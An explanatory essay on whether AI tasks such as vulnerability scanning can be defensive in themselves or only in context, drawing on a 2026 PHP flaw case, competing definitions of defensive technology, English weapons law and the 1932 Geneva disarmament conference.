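# Can an AI task be defensive in itself, or only in context?

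## What it means to call an AI task defensive

In debates about AI and security, a defensive task is one given to an AI system to protect someone from harm. The usual examples are searching software for flaws, tracking dangerous pathogens, and designing vaccines and drugs against them. People dispute the label because attackers use many of the same skills and often take the same steps. Some writers hold that certain tasks reliably favor defense no matter who performs them. Others think the label always depends on who performs the task, for whom, and with what results.

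An AI system that reads a program's source code and reports a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, does the same work whoever receives the report. The people who maintain the program can use the report to write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but the report also helps a criminal write an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to break in.

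According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, researchers used AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI to scan PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70 percent of websites. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported two critical vulnerabilities in PHP. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two in audits. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, described how one of them worked in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as valid. Under the right conditions, someone without a password could then run code on the server.

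The maintainers worked on a repair for about ten weeks. Shortly before the planned release, rumors appeared on social media and details leaked, so the maintainers moved the announcement forward by a day, to October 21. Booth (2026) reported in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that attempted exploits surged while researchers raced to patch.

### Five things people call defensive

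People who call work like this defensive may mean the system's capability, a tool, the task, a single act, or the whole project. In the PHP case, whether the label fits depends on which of these they mean.

A capability is what a system can do, whatever anyone asks of it. Here it was the ability to read a large body of code and trace a small error to its worst consequence, which is useful for both attack and defense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that what lets an attacker discover vulnerabilities quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026). Finding flaws also no longer requires expertise. *I've never hunted for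 a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites run, in six hours. Otto reported the flaw, but the models would have been just as useful to someone who meant to keep it secret.

A tool's design affects how defensive it is. A scanner that sends its findings only to a project's own security team is more defensive than a general model that answers anybody, even if both use the same model. An exploit is also a tool, and although its only direct function is to break in, it can help with repairs. An outside audit found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024, but the fix stalled for months, partly because nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server. According to the foundation, the repair became its security team's top priority only after the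 August 2026 reports made the full impact clear.

A task here means a job described by its steps, its result and who receives the result. "Find vulnerabilities in PHP and send them privately to its maintainers" and "find vulnerabilities in PHP and sell them to the highest bidder" share every step except the last. Most people would call only the first defensive.

People whose purpose is defensive can still do things that help attackers. Calif, the firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its demonstration attack working against several targets. The firm deleted it, but copies circulated and, the foundation said, sped up other people's attempts to build exploits. The foundation also said that on the morning of October 21, the security company Chainguard published software containing the fix before the official release. This protected Chainguard's users a little sooner,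 but it also let any attacker study the fix and work out the flaw while every other PHP user was still waiting.

The project as a whole ran from the August report to the patches and beyond, so judging it means considering both its aims and its results. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, which counts heavily in the project's favor. However, versions of PHP older than 8.2 received no patch, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get one. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the October repair was incomplete and that the maintainers had to return to it in November. On this record, the project still deserves to be called defensive, though the leaked video does not.

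People arguing about defensive AI often go wrong by switching between projects, capabilities, tasks and acts without saying so. For example, a company may run a defensive project and conclude that the capability it built is defensive, or a critic may point to one harmful act and condemn the task.

### Intrinsic and contextual properties

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it on its own, and extrinsic or contextual if it depends on how the thing relates to other things. A coin's mass is intrinsic, but its buying power is extrinsic because it depends on the country, the year and the shopkeeper.

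An intrinsically defensive task would be defensive in every setting, whoever does it and whoever gets the result. A task is defensive by context when the label depends on who does it, for whom, on what system or with what controls. Reporting the PHP flaws is defensive by context, because the label does not hold for every recipient. Writing the recipient into the task description, as in the example of the maintainers above, only records some of that context.

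An intermediate position is that a thing's own properties can make it much better suited to one use than another without ruling the other out. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel 2024) takes an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a coffee machine, which people can misuse for many bad things but normally use to make coffee. Hähnel divides views on harmful uses of technology into three camps. Determinists focus on the object's properties. Intentionalists focus on what the user means to do, and think almost any harmless object can become a weapon. Social contextualists focus on the relations among the people and institutions that develop, exchange and use the object. Hähnel sides with the contextualists but holds that a technology's own properties and somebody's intention to misuse it also matter. Much of the disagreement over AI tasks is about how much one can judge from an object's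 own properties before having to ask about people.

### The English rule on offensive weapons

Criminal courts in England and Wales have had to sort objects in just this way since 1953. The Prevention of Crime Act of that year makes it an offense to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or reasonable excuse. An article can qualify in three ways, which Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Offensive weapons*, illustrate from the cases:

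| How the article qualifies | Examples | Must the prosecution prove intent to injure? |
|---|---|---|
| Made for causing injury | Bayonet, knuckle-duster, flick knife | No |
| Adapted for causing injury | Chair leg studded with nails, potato with razor blades in it | No |
| Merely intended for causing injury | Cricket bat, stone, drum of pepper | Yes |

The rule on offensive weapons is partly intrinsic and partly contextual. A knuckle-duster counts as an offensive weapon whatever its carrier intends, but a cricket bat counts only if the carrier intends to injure someone with it. Any article can count on that basis, although the prosecution will struggle to prove intent if the article is unlikely to hurt anyone.

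AI systems and their products fit the scheme fairly well. An exploit is like the flick knife because it is made for breaking in. A general model that reads code is like the cricket bat. Bengio and colleagues cite an example of adaptation from chemistry, in which researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

Context matters even for a knuckle-duster, because the person carrying it may have a reasonable excuse. A soldier may carry a rifle and a police officer a truncheon as a matter of duty, much as a hired security tester may hold an exploit. But a protective motive is not enough on its own. Ormerod and Laird describe a man who reasonably feared a violent attack and carried an iron bar, meaning to use it only to defend himself. The court found no reasonable excuse, because the threat must be imminent and particular.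 A developer who sincerely describes a tool as "for defense" is in a similar position.

Courts also distinguish an object from what someone does with it. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Kalinga* (2026), a man in a street fight took a crutch from a passer-by and, within a second or two, struck his opponent with it. The judges quashed his conviction for having an offensive weapon because taking the crutch was part of the assault, but his assault conviction stood. One harmful use of an object does not by itself settle how to classify it, and the same caution applies to a single bad use of an AI system.

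The comparison has two limits. First, the Act only separates offensive weapons from everything else. A cricket bat that nobody means to swing at a person is not an offensive weapon, but that doesn't make it defensive. Likewise, showing that an AI task is not offensive doesn't show that it is defensive. Second, a defender and an attacker can have the same flaw report at once, unlike a knife, and the attacker may need very little of it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from only a rough idea of the problem, before a public patch was available.

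### Dual use and the offense-defense balance

Something is dual use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, where the European Union's 2021 regulation still applies it to items with both civil and military uses, but writers on AI usually use it in the broader sense. Calling a capability dual use means only that both uses are possible, not that either is more likely or has a greater effect.

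The offense-defense balance is how easy attack is compared with defense in a given field. When it shifts toward defenders, attacks take more resources or do less damage. For example, in July 2026, three months before the PHP leak, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported the view of a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck that AI was, for the time being, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

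### Who relies on the label

Funders use the label "defensive" to choose projects. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, which helps manage Linux Foundation money for open-source security. A month later, the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) listed what the work involved, including access to AI models and a budget for scanning PHP projects. An attacker might buy the same things. The grant counts as defensive because of who runs the scans and how they use the findings, so a funder has to look at the whole project.

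AI companies use the label "defensive" to decide who gets a model. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers now limit certain products in cybersecurity and biology to organizations they have vetted. A company that applies the label too freely equips attackers, but applying it too sparingly keeps useful tools from defenders, while attackers can still download a capable open-weight model and run it where no company can monitor its use.

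Some researchers would also use the label to choose the first jobs for very capable AI, so that protections improve before the dangers grow. Whether any task is intrinsically defensive matters most for this use. A funder can visit the laboratory, read the disclosure policy and stop paying. But someone who is unsure who will end up with the results, or whether the AI system itself is trustworthy, gets little reassurance from a task that is defensive only because reliable people surround it.

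### An order for judging a task

The first step in judging whether an AI task is defensive is to write down its steps, its result, and who receives the result. The second is to choose a definition of "defensive", because two people who agree on every fact about a task can still disagree about whether the word applies. Governments have long tried to separate offensive from defensive weapons, and knowing how well their tests worked would help in deciding whether to rely on a similar one.

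The judge can then go through the steps of the task, whether it concerns software flaws or pathogens, and mark where a defender's work starts to differ from an attacker's. Once the steps are laid out, the judge can apply the strictest test, which is whether the task would still be defensive no matter who carried it out. If it would not, the judge has to estimate which side gains more from it, by how much and for how long. Conditions on access, disclosure and timing come last, because setting them sensibly requires knowing which step is dangerous and who would benefit from it.

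## Choosing a definition of "defensive"

Writers use at least five definitions of a defensive technology. Most of these writers had whole technologies in mind, such as vaccines or firewalls, but the definitions also work for a single, fully described AI task. The definitions agree on easy cases but differ on harder ones, because some concern a technology's effect on other dangers, while others concern the tool itself, what people do with it, or the state of affairs it protects.

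### Five definitions

The oldest of the five began as a proposal about the timing of new technologies. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that the world probably cannot stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He named this policy differential technological development, and many writers now call it differential technology development. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and slower work on biological warfare agents.

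On this view, a technology is defensive because of its effect on dangers from elsewhere. A development that helps attack and defense equally is neutral. Bostrom made one exception, which depends on who the developer is. A neutral development is an advantage if it comes from a country "we identify as responsible", because it adds to that country's lead over possible enemies.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. The forum post that announced the paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, defines each in one line. A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology. A substitute technology offers similar benefits with less risk. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, later gave examples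 in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that draws on the paper. He classes carbon capture as a safety technology because it cuts the emissions of a fossil fuel power plant, seat belts and airbags as defensive, and clean energy as a substitute for fossil fuels.

The line between safety and defensive technologies can be thin. Sandberg calls the seat belt defensive because it leaves the basic technology of the car unchanged, but it is part of the car, so one could just as well call it a modification. The line is clearer for AI, where training a model to refuse requests for malware is a safety measure and a program that catches malware on the victim's computer is defensive. Under the narrow meaning, a defensive technology is not necessarily the best option, since a safety measure or a substitute may remove more of the risk.

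Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and the main advocate of defensive acceleration (d/acc), puts more weight on the tool itself. D/acc is the program of speeding up technologies that favor defense. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants tools that by their nature help people who build and protect more than people who destroy. Such tools would keep people safe without anyone assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. Buterin imagines a pandemic scare in 2042 in which air filters already installed in buildings slow the virus. About 60 percent of people also put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and together these measures stop the spread.

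Of the five definitions, Buterin's comes closest to treating defensiveness as intrinsic. It still makes defensiveness a matter of degree, because a tool that protects better than it destroys can do some damage. It also depends partly on context, since Buterin adds that the tool should not give more power to a central authority, which is often the source of the risk.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, start from nearly the opposite position, that advanced AI systems are, with some exceptions, neutral between attack and defense. For example, the pattern recognition that spots odd behavior on a network can also help someone build an attack that evades detection. Whether a system serves attack or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and the same system may favor attackers in one field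 and defenders in another. They therefore define defensive AI applications as systems "designed or utilized to protect, detect, and respond to threats", and add that these make societies safer. The rest of their paper sets out six factors that influence whether a system favors attack or defense.

The phrase "designed or utilized" causes a difficulty because Corsi and colleagues also use it to define offensive applications, as systems designed or utilized to attack. If a company designs a system to protect people and a criminal uses it to attack them, the system meets both definitions. Anyone applying the definitions has to consider design and use separately and decide which matters more.

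In *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, defensive technologies are those that preserve the status quo. They do this in three ways:

- Securing technologies make sure that what people intend to happen does happen. Encryption and firewalls are examples.
- Assuring technologies give warning of change, as pandemic forecasts and systems for monitoring threats do.
- Insuring technologies help people return to normal afterwards, as insurance does, or limit the damage at the time, as fire sprinklers do.

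This definition is the broadest because it doesn't require an attacker. A sprinkler counts as defensive even if the fire was an accident. The essayist calls tools against deliberate attack "narrowly defensive" and treats them as a subset.

### One network monitor, three owners

Suppose an AI system watches a computer network for intruders. It reads the network's traffic and login records, learns what normal activity looks like, and alerts the owner to anything unusual, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night.

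If a hospital runs this monitor on its own network, the task is defensive under all five definitions. The monitor reduces the hazard from hacking tools, as Bostrom's definition requires. It does so without changing the tools themselves, so Sandbrink and colleagues would class it as defensive and not as a safety technology. An alert is far more useful for stopping a break-in than for committing one, which meets Buterin's definition. Corsi and colleagues list intrusion detection systems among their examples, and the essay counts monitoring current threats as assuring.

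The verdicts change when the software has a different owner. A ransomware gang, which locks up its victims' files and demands payment, could run the same software on its own servers to detect break-ins by police hackers. A government could run it on a whole country's internet traffic and treat members of a banned opposition party as the intruders. None of these writers discusses either case, so the table applies their definitions to both.

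| Definition | Hospital, own network | Ransomware gang, own servers | Government, whole country's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: reduces the hazards of other technologies | Yes | No, because it shields a hazard | Disputed, since Bostrom lists surveillance as risk-reducing |
| Sandbrink and colleagues: lowers the risk from a technology without modifying it | Yes | No, unless the police tools count as the risk | Depends on which risk the government names |
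| Buterin: works better for protecting than for destroying, without centralizing power | Yes | Yes | No, because it centralizes power |
| Corsi and colleagues: designed or utilized to protect, and makes society safer | Yes | Yes by use, no by effect on society | Yes by design, doubtful by effect on society |
| *Beyond Defensive Technology*: preserves the status quo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gang passes Buterin's test because the test doesn't assume that good people are in charge, and a tool that protects whoever holds it will also protect criminals. Only the status-quo definition gives the same answer for all three owners, because it leaves open whether the thing defended is worth defending. It therefore allows "defensive" to be an intrinsic label, but that label is a weak reason to fund or release anything.

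The verdict on the hospital's monitor is also somewhat uncertain. An attacker who obtains a copy of the monitor can practice a break-in against it until it raises no alert. If this practice helped attackers as much as the alerts helped hospitals, the monitor would be neutral on Bostrom's definition. Knowing whether it does requires evidence about how attackers and defenders use the software, as well as a definition.

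### Why informed people disagree

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has discussed cases like these with many people and reports in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that they often deny there is any ambiguity, but for opposite reasons. Some call brain-computer interfaces, which link a person's brain to a machine, obviously defensive because they could help people keep up with advanced AI. Others call them obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to influence or dominate individuals. Nielsen found this disagreement among well-informed and thoughtful people, and thinks it matters because funders increasingly support work labeled differential technology development. If they label a technology wrongly, they may fund work that causes more problems than it solves.

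One of Nielsen's examples is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an enemy's attack and hit back. It can look offensive because it allows one country to devastate another, or defensive because its purpose is to dissuade other countries from using nuclear weapons. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "defensive" means. The force is offensive under Buterin's test, because a warhead can only destroy, but defensive under the status-quo definition, because the threat of retaliation helps keep the peace.

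A definition doesn't fully settle the question. Nielsen notes that the answer may also depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. Missile shields raise a similar problem, because a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to attack.

People can agree that a defensive technology is one that reduces hazards, yet disagree about whether geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is defensive, because they forecast different results. Many see it as protection against climate change. The climate scientist Alan Robock, whom Nielsen cites, has identified many risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon, which would disrupt the food supply of a large population.

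They may also have different versions of a technology or task in mind. Nielsen says that Bostrom treated geoengineering as obviously offensive in 2019, but the advice Nielsen quotes is narrower. Bostrom warned against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. A method that only a large group of governments could carry out would not fall under that warning. Similarly, a vague description of an AI task, such as "monitor for threats", can cover both the hospital's task and the government's.

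Surveillance is harder to classify. Bostrom listed it in 2002 among technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, alongside information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence. He argued that such technologies would make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and points out that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

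The idea still has supporters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how governments could prevent AI catastrophes, mentions that surveillance technologies may prevent harm when many people have access to advanced AI. It also expresses doubt that defensive technologies will be good enough in every field where they are needed, so correctly labeling a technology "defensive" would not show that it provides enough protection.

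Buterin's position helps explain what the two sides disagree about. He objects to centralized schemes, such as one in which everybody wears a device that continuously uploads audio and video for machines to interpret. But he is enthusiastic about testing wastewater for pathogens and about air sensors that thousands of people carry, provided that cryptography keeps the data private. He objects to a central authority being able to watch individuals, which is also the main difference between the hospital's monitor and the government's.

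What counts as defensive can also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom named superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as especially worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and the arrival of defenses against it. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technology development. He wonders whether people's judgments follow whichever risk is most on their minds, since in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. He still finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential.

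Nielsen therefore recommends that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reconsider whether a line of work should be called defensive. This seems right for AI tasks in particular, since a new model can change what an attacker can do with the same result.

### When the status quo does not deserve defending

*Beyond Defensive Technology* also contains an objection to relying on its own definition. If defensive technologies preserve the status quo, they do so even when the status quo is bad. It describes a hypothetical dictator who installs AI models on a country's computers to monitor internet use. Most people would call research that makes models harder to manipulate defensive, but it would also make the surveillance harder for the dictator's subjects to evade. Encryption can protect dangerous biological information but also hide images of child abuse. Software that predicts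 threats to public order can also predict an uprising.

Good defenses can also make their owner more aggressive. A country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war, and the bunkers might even provoke its enemies to attack.

The essayist does not conclude that defensive technology is usually harmful. People agree that many things are worth preserving, and hardly anyone wants fires, pandemics or machine breakdowns. The objection is strongest when the "threat" is a group of people who want to change something. It therefore applies less to tracking a natural outbreak than to monitoring a network, where the perceived threat is always a person, who may occasionally be in the right.

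Under definitions that require a safer society or fewer hazards, a judge can refuse to call the dictator's system defensive. But the judge must first decide what makes a society safer, and the dictator will have an answer to that question too, so these definitions don't clearly avoid the objection. The status-quo definition at least separates whether a task defends something from whether that thing deserves defending.

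### When prediction is possible

Sandberg accepts that people are often bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg also considers the overall value of the internet, encryption and human enhancement unsettled or deeply contested.

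Sandberg replies to the skeptics that a judgment can be unreliable but still possible in some cases. For example, it is fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly negative. Nielsen concedes much of this, writing that it is often reasonably clear whether current technologies raise or lower risk, and gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as examples. Nielsen's doubts are mainly about the broad, long-run effects of new technologies, which the idea of differential technology development was introduced to think about.

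According to Sandberg, prediction is generally easier in three situations:

- The risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Scientists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.
- The technology improves in small steps. People could foresee that large language models would enable new scams by scaling up what earlier language software did.
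- The technology spreads slowly or under control, so that people can observe its effects and respond, as they did with car safety.

Sandberg adds that a protective technology is easier to judge when it acts directly on the problem and when people agree on how to measure success. General-purpose technologies are harder to judge because their effects are unpredictable and often mixed.

Sandberg's treatment of encryption shows how much the description matters. Sandberg counts encryption in general as contested, but calls new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers a clear example of differential technology development. The two judgments are compatible because the second concerns a specific remedy for a specific threat, that future quantum computers will break nearly all current encryption.

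By these standards a general-purpose AI model is hard to classify, which fits the view of Corsi and colleagues that such systems are mostly neutral. But a narrow task may be easy to classify. The hospital's monitor acts directly on break-ins, the hospital's staff can test how many it catches, and it improves on a kind of software that already exists. The condition of slow spread is harder to meet, because capable models reach the public quickly. Someone judging an AI task should therefore give more weight to what an attacker could do with the result than to the hope of noticing and correcting problems in time.

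### Using the label

Sandbrink and colleagues have become more cautious about what their categories can decide. *Differential technology development* (2022), the first version of their paper, presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. By the end of 2023 they were describing it as one lens that could help generate options for governing technology, which decision-makers would then weigh more fully, and they said it was no substitute for broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the same three kinds of risk-reducing technology. However, the later versions suggest delaying or halting risk-increasing technologies, whereas the first version's abstract suggested only delaying them.

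These revisions keep the meaning of "defensive" but make less depend on it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to weapons. It says clean distinctions between offensive and defensive systems are generally difficult to draw, because so much depends on use, but that the terms are useful as rough guides in debate.

For AI tasks, Sandbrink and colleagues' definition is the best place to start because it requires the judge to name the threat. A hospital can test whether a monitor lowers the risk that intruders steal patient records, but it is hard to check a claim that the monitor is simply "defensive". The next question depends on how much control the judge will have. A funder keeps some control over a project, so it can ask, as Corsi and colleagues do, what the people involved will use the system for. A company about to publish a tool for anyone to download has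 no such control, so it should ask, as Buterin does, whether the tool would still do more to protect than to destroy if it were used by someone the company would never have chosen.

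## How governments have tried to separate offensive from defensive weapons

In 1932 sixty-one states met in Geneva at a League of Nations disarmament conference and tried to sort the main weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. The delegates approved a principle called qualitative disarmament, which meant banning certain kinds of weapon for everybody or putting them under international control. If every country gave up the arms best suited to invasion, defenders would be safer, and nobody would have to judge which governments were peaceful.

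On April 22 the conference told its commissions on land, naval and air arms to select the weapons "whose character is the most specifically offensive", along with those most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians. The commissions' reports from early June, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), record far more disagreement than agreement.

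### Ships, tanks, guns and aircraft

The Naval Commission began by conceding that nearly all naval weapons are to some extent both offensive and defensive, and that the mixture varies with each country's circumstances. Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia then declared that battleships were not specifically offensive and were the backbone of defense for countries with long sea routes to protect. Italy said that it too had long coasts and vital sea routes, but called battleships specifically offensive. Seventeen other delegations said that a battleship became more offensive as its tonnage and guns grew, but they did not agree on a limit. Germany suggested 10,000 tons and 11-inch guns, the limits that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on it after the First World War. Germany's new "pocket battleships" were officially within those limits. Time magazine reported that when a French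 delegate called the pocket battleship definitely offensive, a German delegate brought up the big ships that had blockaded Germany's ports during the war.

Several delegations changed sides on submarines. The United States now considered them specifically offensive, because they could prepare in secret and attack suddenly, and the victim's own submarines were not an adequate defense. Britain wanted to abolish submarines as a threat to civilians, since a submarine has no room for the crew of a merchant ship it sinks. France, Poland, Finland and others thought submarines were clearly defensive and the best protection a small or medium navy could have. Spain considered submarines above 1,000 tons offensive, while Japan said that size made no difference and that its own should be allowed to reach at least 2,000 tons. China and Italy said that countries needed submarines for defense as long as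 battleships existed, but that submarines would become offensive if battleships disappeared.

The classification of contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, could depend on where a navy laid them. Several delegations called them specifically offensive outside coastal waters, and others called them definitely defensive inside those waters.

The Land Commission had trouble defining a tank because its experts could find no precise technical line between tanks and armored cars. Many delegations wanted to class all tanks as offensive, while Britain proposed including only those above 25 tons and France only those above 70 tons. France argued that lighter tanks could not assault a permanent fortress and that defenders needed tanks for counterattacks. The experts estimated that, in favorable conditions, a country could begin producing improvised tanks from tractors and similar vehicles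 within three weeks. Poland therefore wanted any limit on tanks to come with measures against converting tractors.

The experts did better with heavy guns, because they asked what a gun could do to a particular target. They agreed that breaking a fortress with about two meters of concrete took a gun of more than 320 millimeters firing shells of more than 500 kilograms, and that about 250 millimeters was enough for one meter of concrete. The commission then agreed unanimously that mobile guns of these types were the most threatening to national defense. Delegations disagreed about smaller guns. Some put the limit at about 100 millimeters, others at 155 or 220, and others thought such guns more necessary to defense than threatening to it. Some also pointed out that the situation mattered, since a country has to attack to drive out an invader who has dug in on its territory.

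Governments disagreed even about fortresses. Germany argued that a fortress near a border could be offensive, because it could shelter troops massing for an invasion and its guns might reach the neighboring country. Belgium replied that fortresses cannot move, so they are almost useless for an invasion. Italy considered border fortresses defensive if the neighbor had similar ones and increasingly offensive if the neighbor had few or none.

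The Air Commission found that it could not just list the bombers, because several important countries used the same airplanes for bombing and scouting. It also could not ignore civil aviation, since the heaviest civil aircraft could carry about 27 tonnes and the heaviest military ones about 15. Nineteen delegations wanted the report to say that the aircraft most effective against another country's defense might also be the most effective for a country's own defense. The other twenty-two did not deny this but voted to leave the sentence out. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to have an air force, proposed classing all military aviation as offensive and lost by 22 votes to 7. All the delegations agreed that bombing from the air gravely threatened civilians.

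### Interest or circumstance

Many of these verdicts suited the countries that gave them. Hugh Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, sent Washington an explanation from an American officer who had sat with the tank experts. According to the officer, the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them, France wanted no restrictions on mechanized warfare, and Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles. The Americans were not neutral either, since they had just called battleships defensive. Japan is a partial exception because it classed aircraft carriers among the most offensive weapons despite having its own, though a ban would also have kept American carriers away from Japan.

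Bias is only part of the explanation, because the countries were also in different positions. An island that imports its food needs a navy to keep its sea routes open, but a battleship from that navy is mainly a threat when it is off a neighbor's coast. Independent judges could correct for bias, but they would still find that a battleship's role depends on its owner and location.

The conference's summer resolution, adopted on July 23, promised a maximum weight for tanks and maximum calibers for guns but left out the figures. By July the British government was advocating the abolition of tanks above 20 tons, according to Hansard (1932), the record of debates in the British Parliament. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) reports that the British draft treaty of March 1933 set the limit at 16 tons and abolished bombing from the air except for "policing" purposes.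 Tanks had not changed in the meantime, so the limit was a matter for bargaining rather than a fact that experts had discovered. A bargained limit can still be useful if everybody keeps to it.

The conference ended in June 1934 without a treaty. According to Davies, the struggle was mainly over Germany's demand for equal rights and France's demand for guarantees against Germany, so the collapse is weak evidence that weapons cannot be sorted into offensive and defensive. The commissions' reports are better evidence, because in them experts agreed about what a weapon could do to a specified target but disagreed about what the weapon was for.

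### Jervis on telling arms apart

The delegates had often confused the question of whether attack or defense has the advantage with the question of whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), separated the two. A security dilemma exists when the steps one country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe, so that they arm in response even if nobody wants a war. Its severity depends on the answers to both questions.

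The two can come apart. On the Western Front in 1916 defenders had a large advantage, but both armies had much the same weapons, and an observer could not have told from the equipment alone which side was about to attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and striking first pays. | The dilemma remains, but countries can often make themselves safe without making others very unsafe. |
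| **They look different** | Peaceful countries can show that they are peaceful, but aggression still pays, so they may need offensive arms too. | The safest case. Countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

When offensive and defensive weapons look different, peaceful countries can recognize one another, get some warning when a neighbor prepares to attack, and agree to ban the weapons that only an attacker needs. The Geneva delegates wanted such a ban. By Jervis's definition of defense, a purely defensive weapon could keep others out of a country's territory but could not enter theirs. Fixed fortifications come closest. Jervis also noted that a peaceful country may need offensive arms to recover lost territory or rescue an ally, and that an aggressor can use defensive arms to hold what it has taken.

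Critics doubt that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart well enough for the distinction to matter. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain, who chaired the Air Commission in 1932, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles can only shoot at targets in the air, but in 1973 Egypt used them to cover its army's attack across the Suez Canal. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy complained that writers used "the offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the features of particular weapons, the relative cost of attack and defense, and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use.

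Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, who defend the theory, answered in 1998 by defining the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the defender's forces. This definition doesn't require labeling individual weapons as offensive or defensive. Tanks matter because they change the cost of a successful attack, even though defenders use them too.

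This reply preserves the idea of a balance, but it does not help an observer work out why a neighbor is buying tanks. It is more useful to look at everything the country buys. In 1932, Belgium argued that the more defensive a country's intentions are, the larger the share of its resources it will put into fortresses instead of its field army. The mix of spending can be informative even if every item in it is ambiguous. It is still imperfect evidence because, as the Spanish delegation noted, a country can build fortresses to free troops for an attack elsewhere.

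### Prohibiting a purpose

One Geneva committee, on chemical and biological weapons, did reach unanimous resolutions. Its fourteen member states finished in seven meetings, according to the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932). They disagreed about whether poison gas was specifically offensive, but decided they didn't need to settle the question because they all agreed that gas threatened civilians. They condemned germ warfare whether or not it met any of the conference's criteria.

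The committee also noticed that a chemical becomes a weapon only when people use it as one. It therefore proposed to ban the use of any harmful substance, including those not yet discovered, to injure an enemy, and to ban devices specially built for that purpose. The proposed ban did not cover disinfectants, medicines, harmless smoke screens or tear gas for the police. The Soviet delegation objected that a ban on wartime use would leave countries free to prepare for chemical war in peacetime.

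Two later treaties deal with preparation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless a country holds them for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, and in types and amounts consistent with those purposes. It also limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents.

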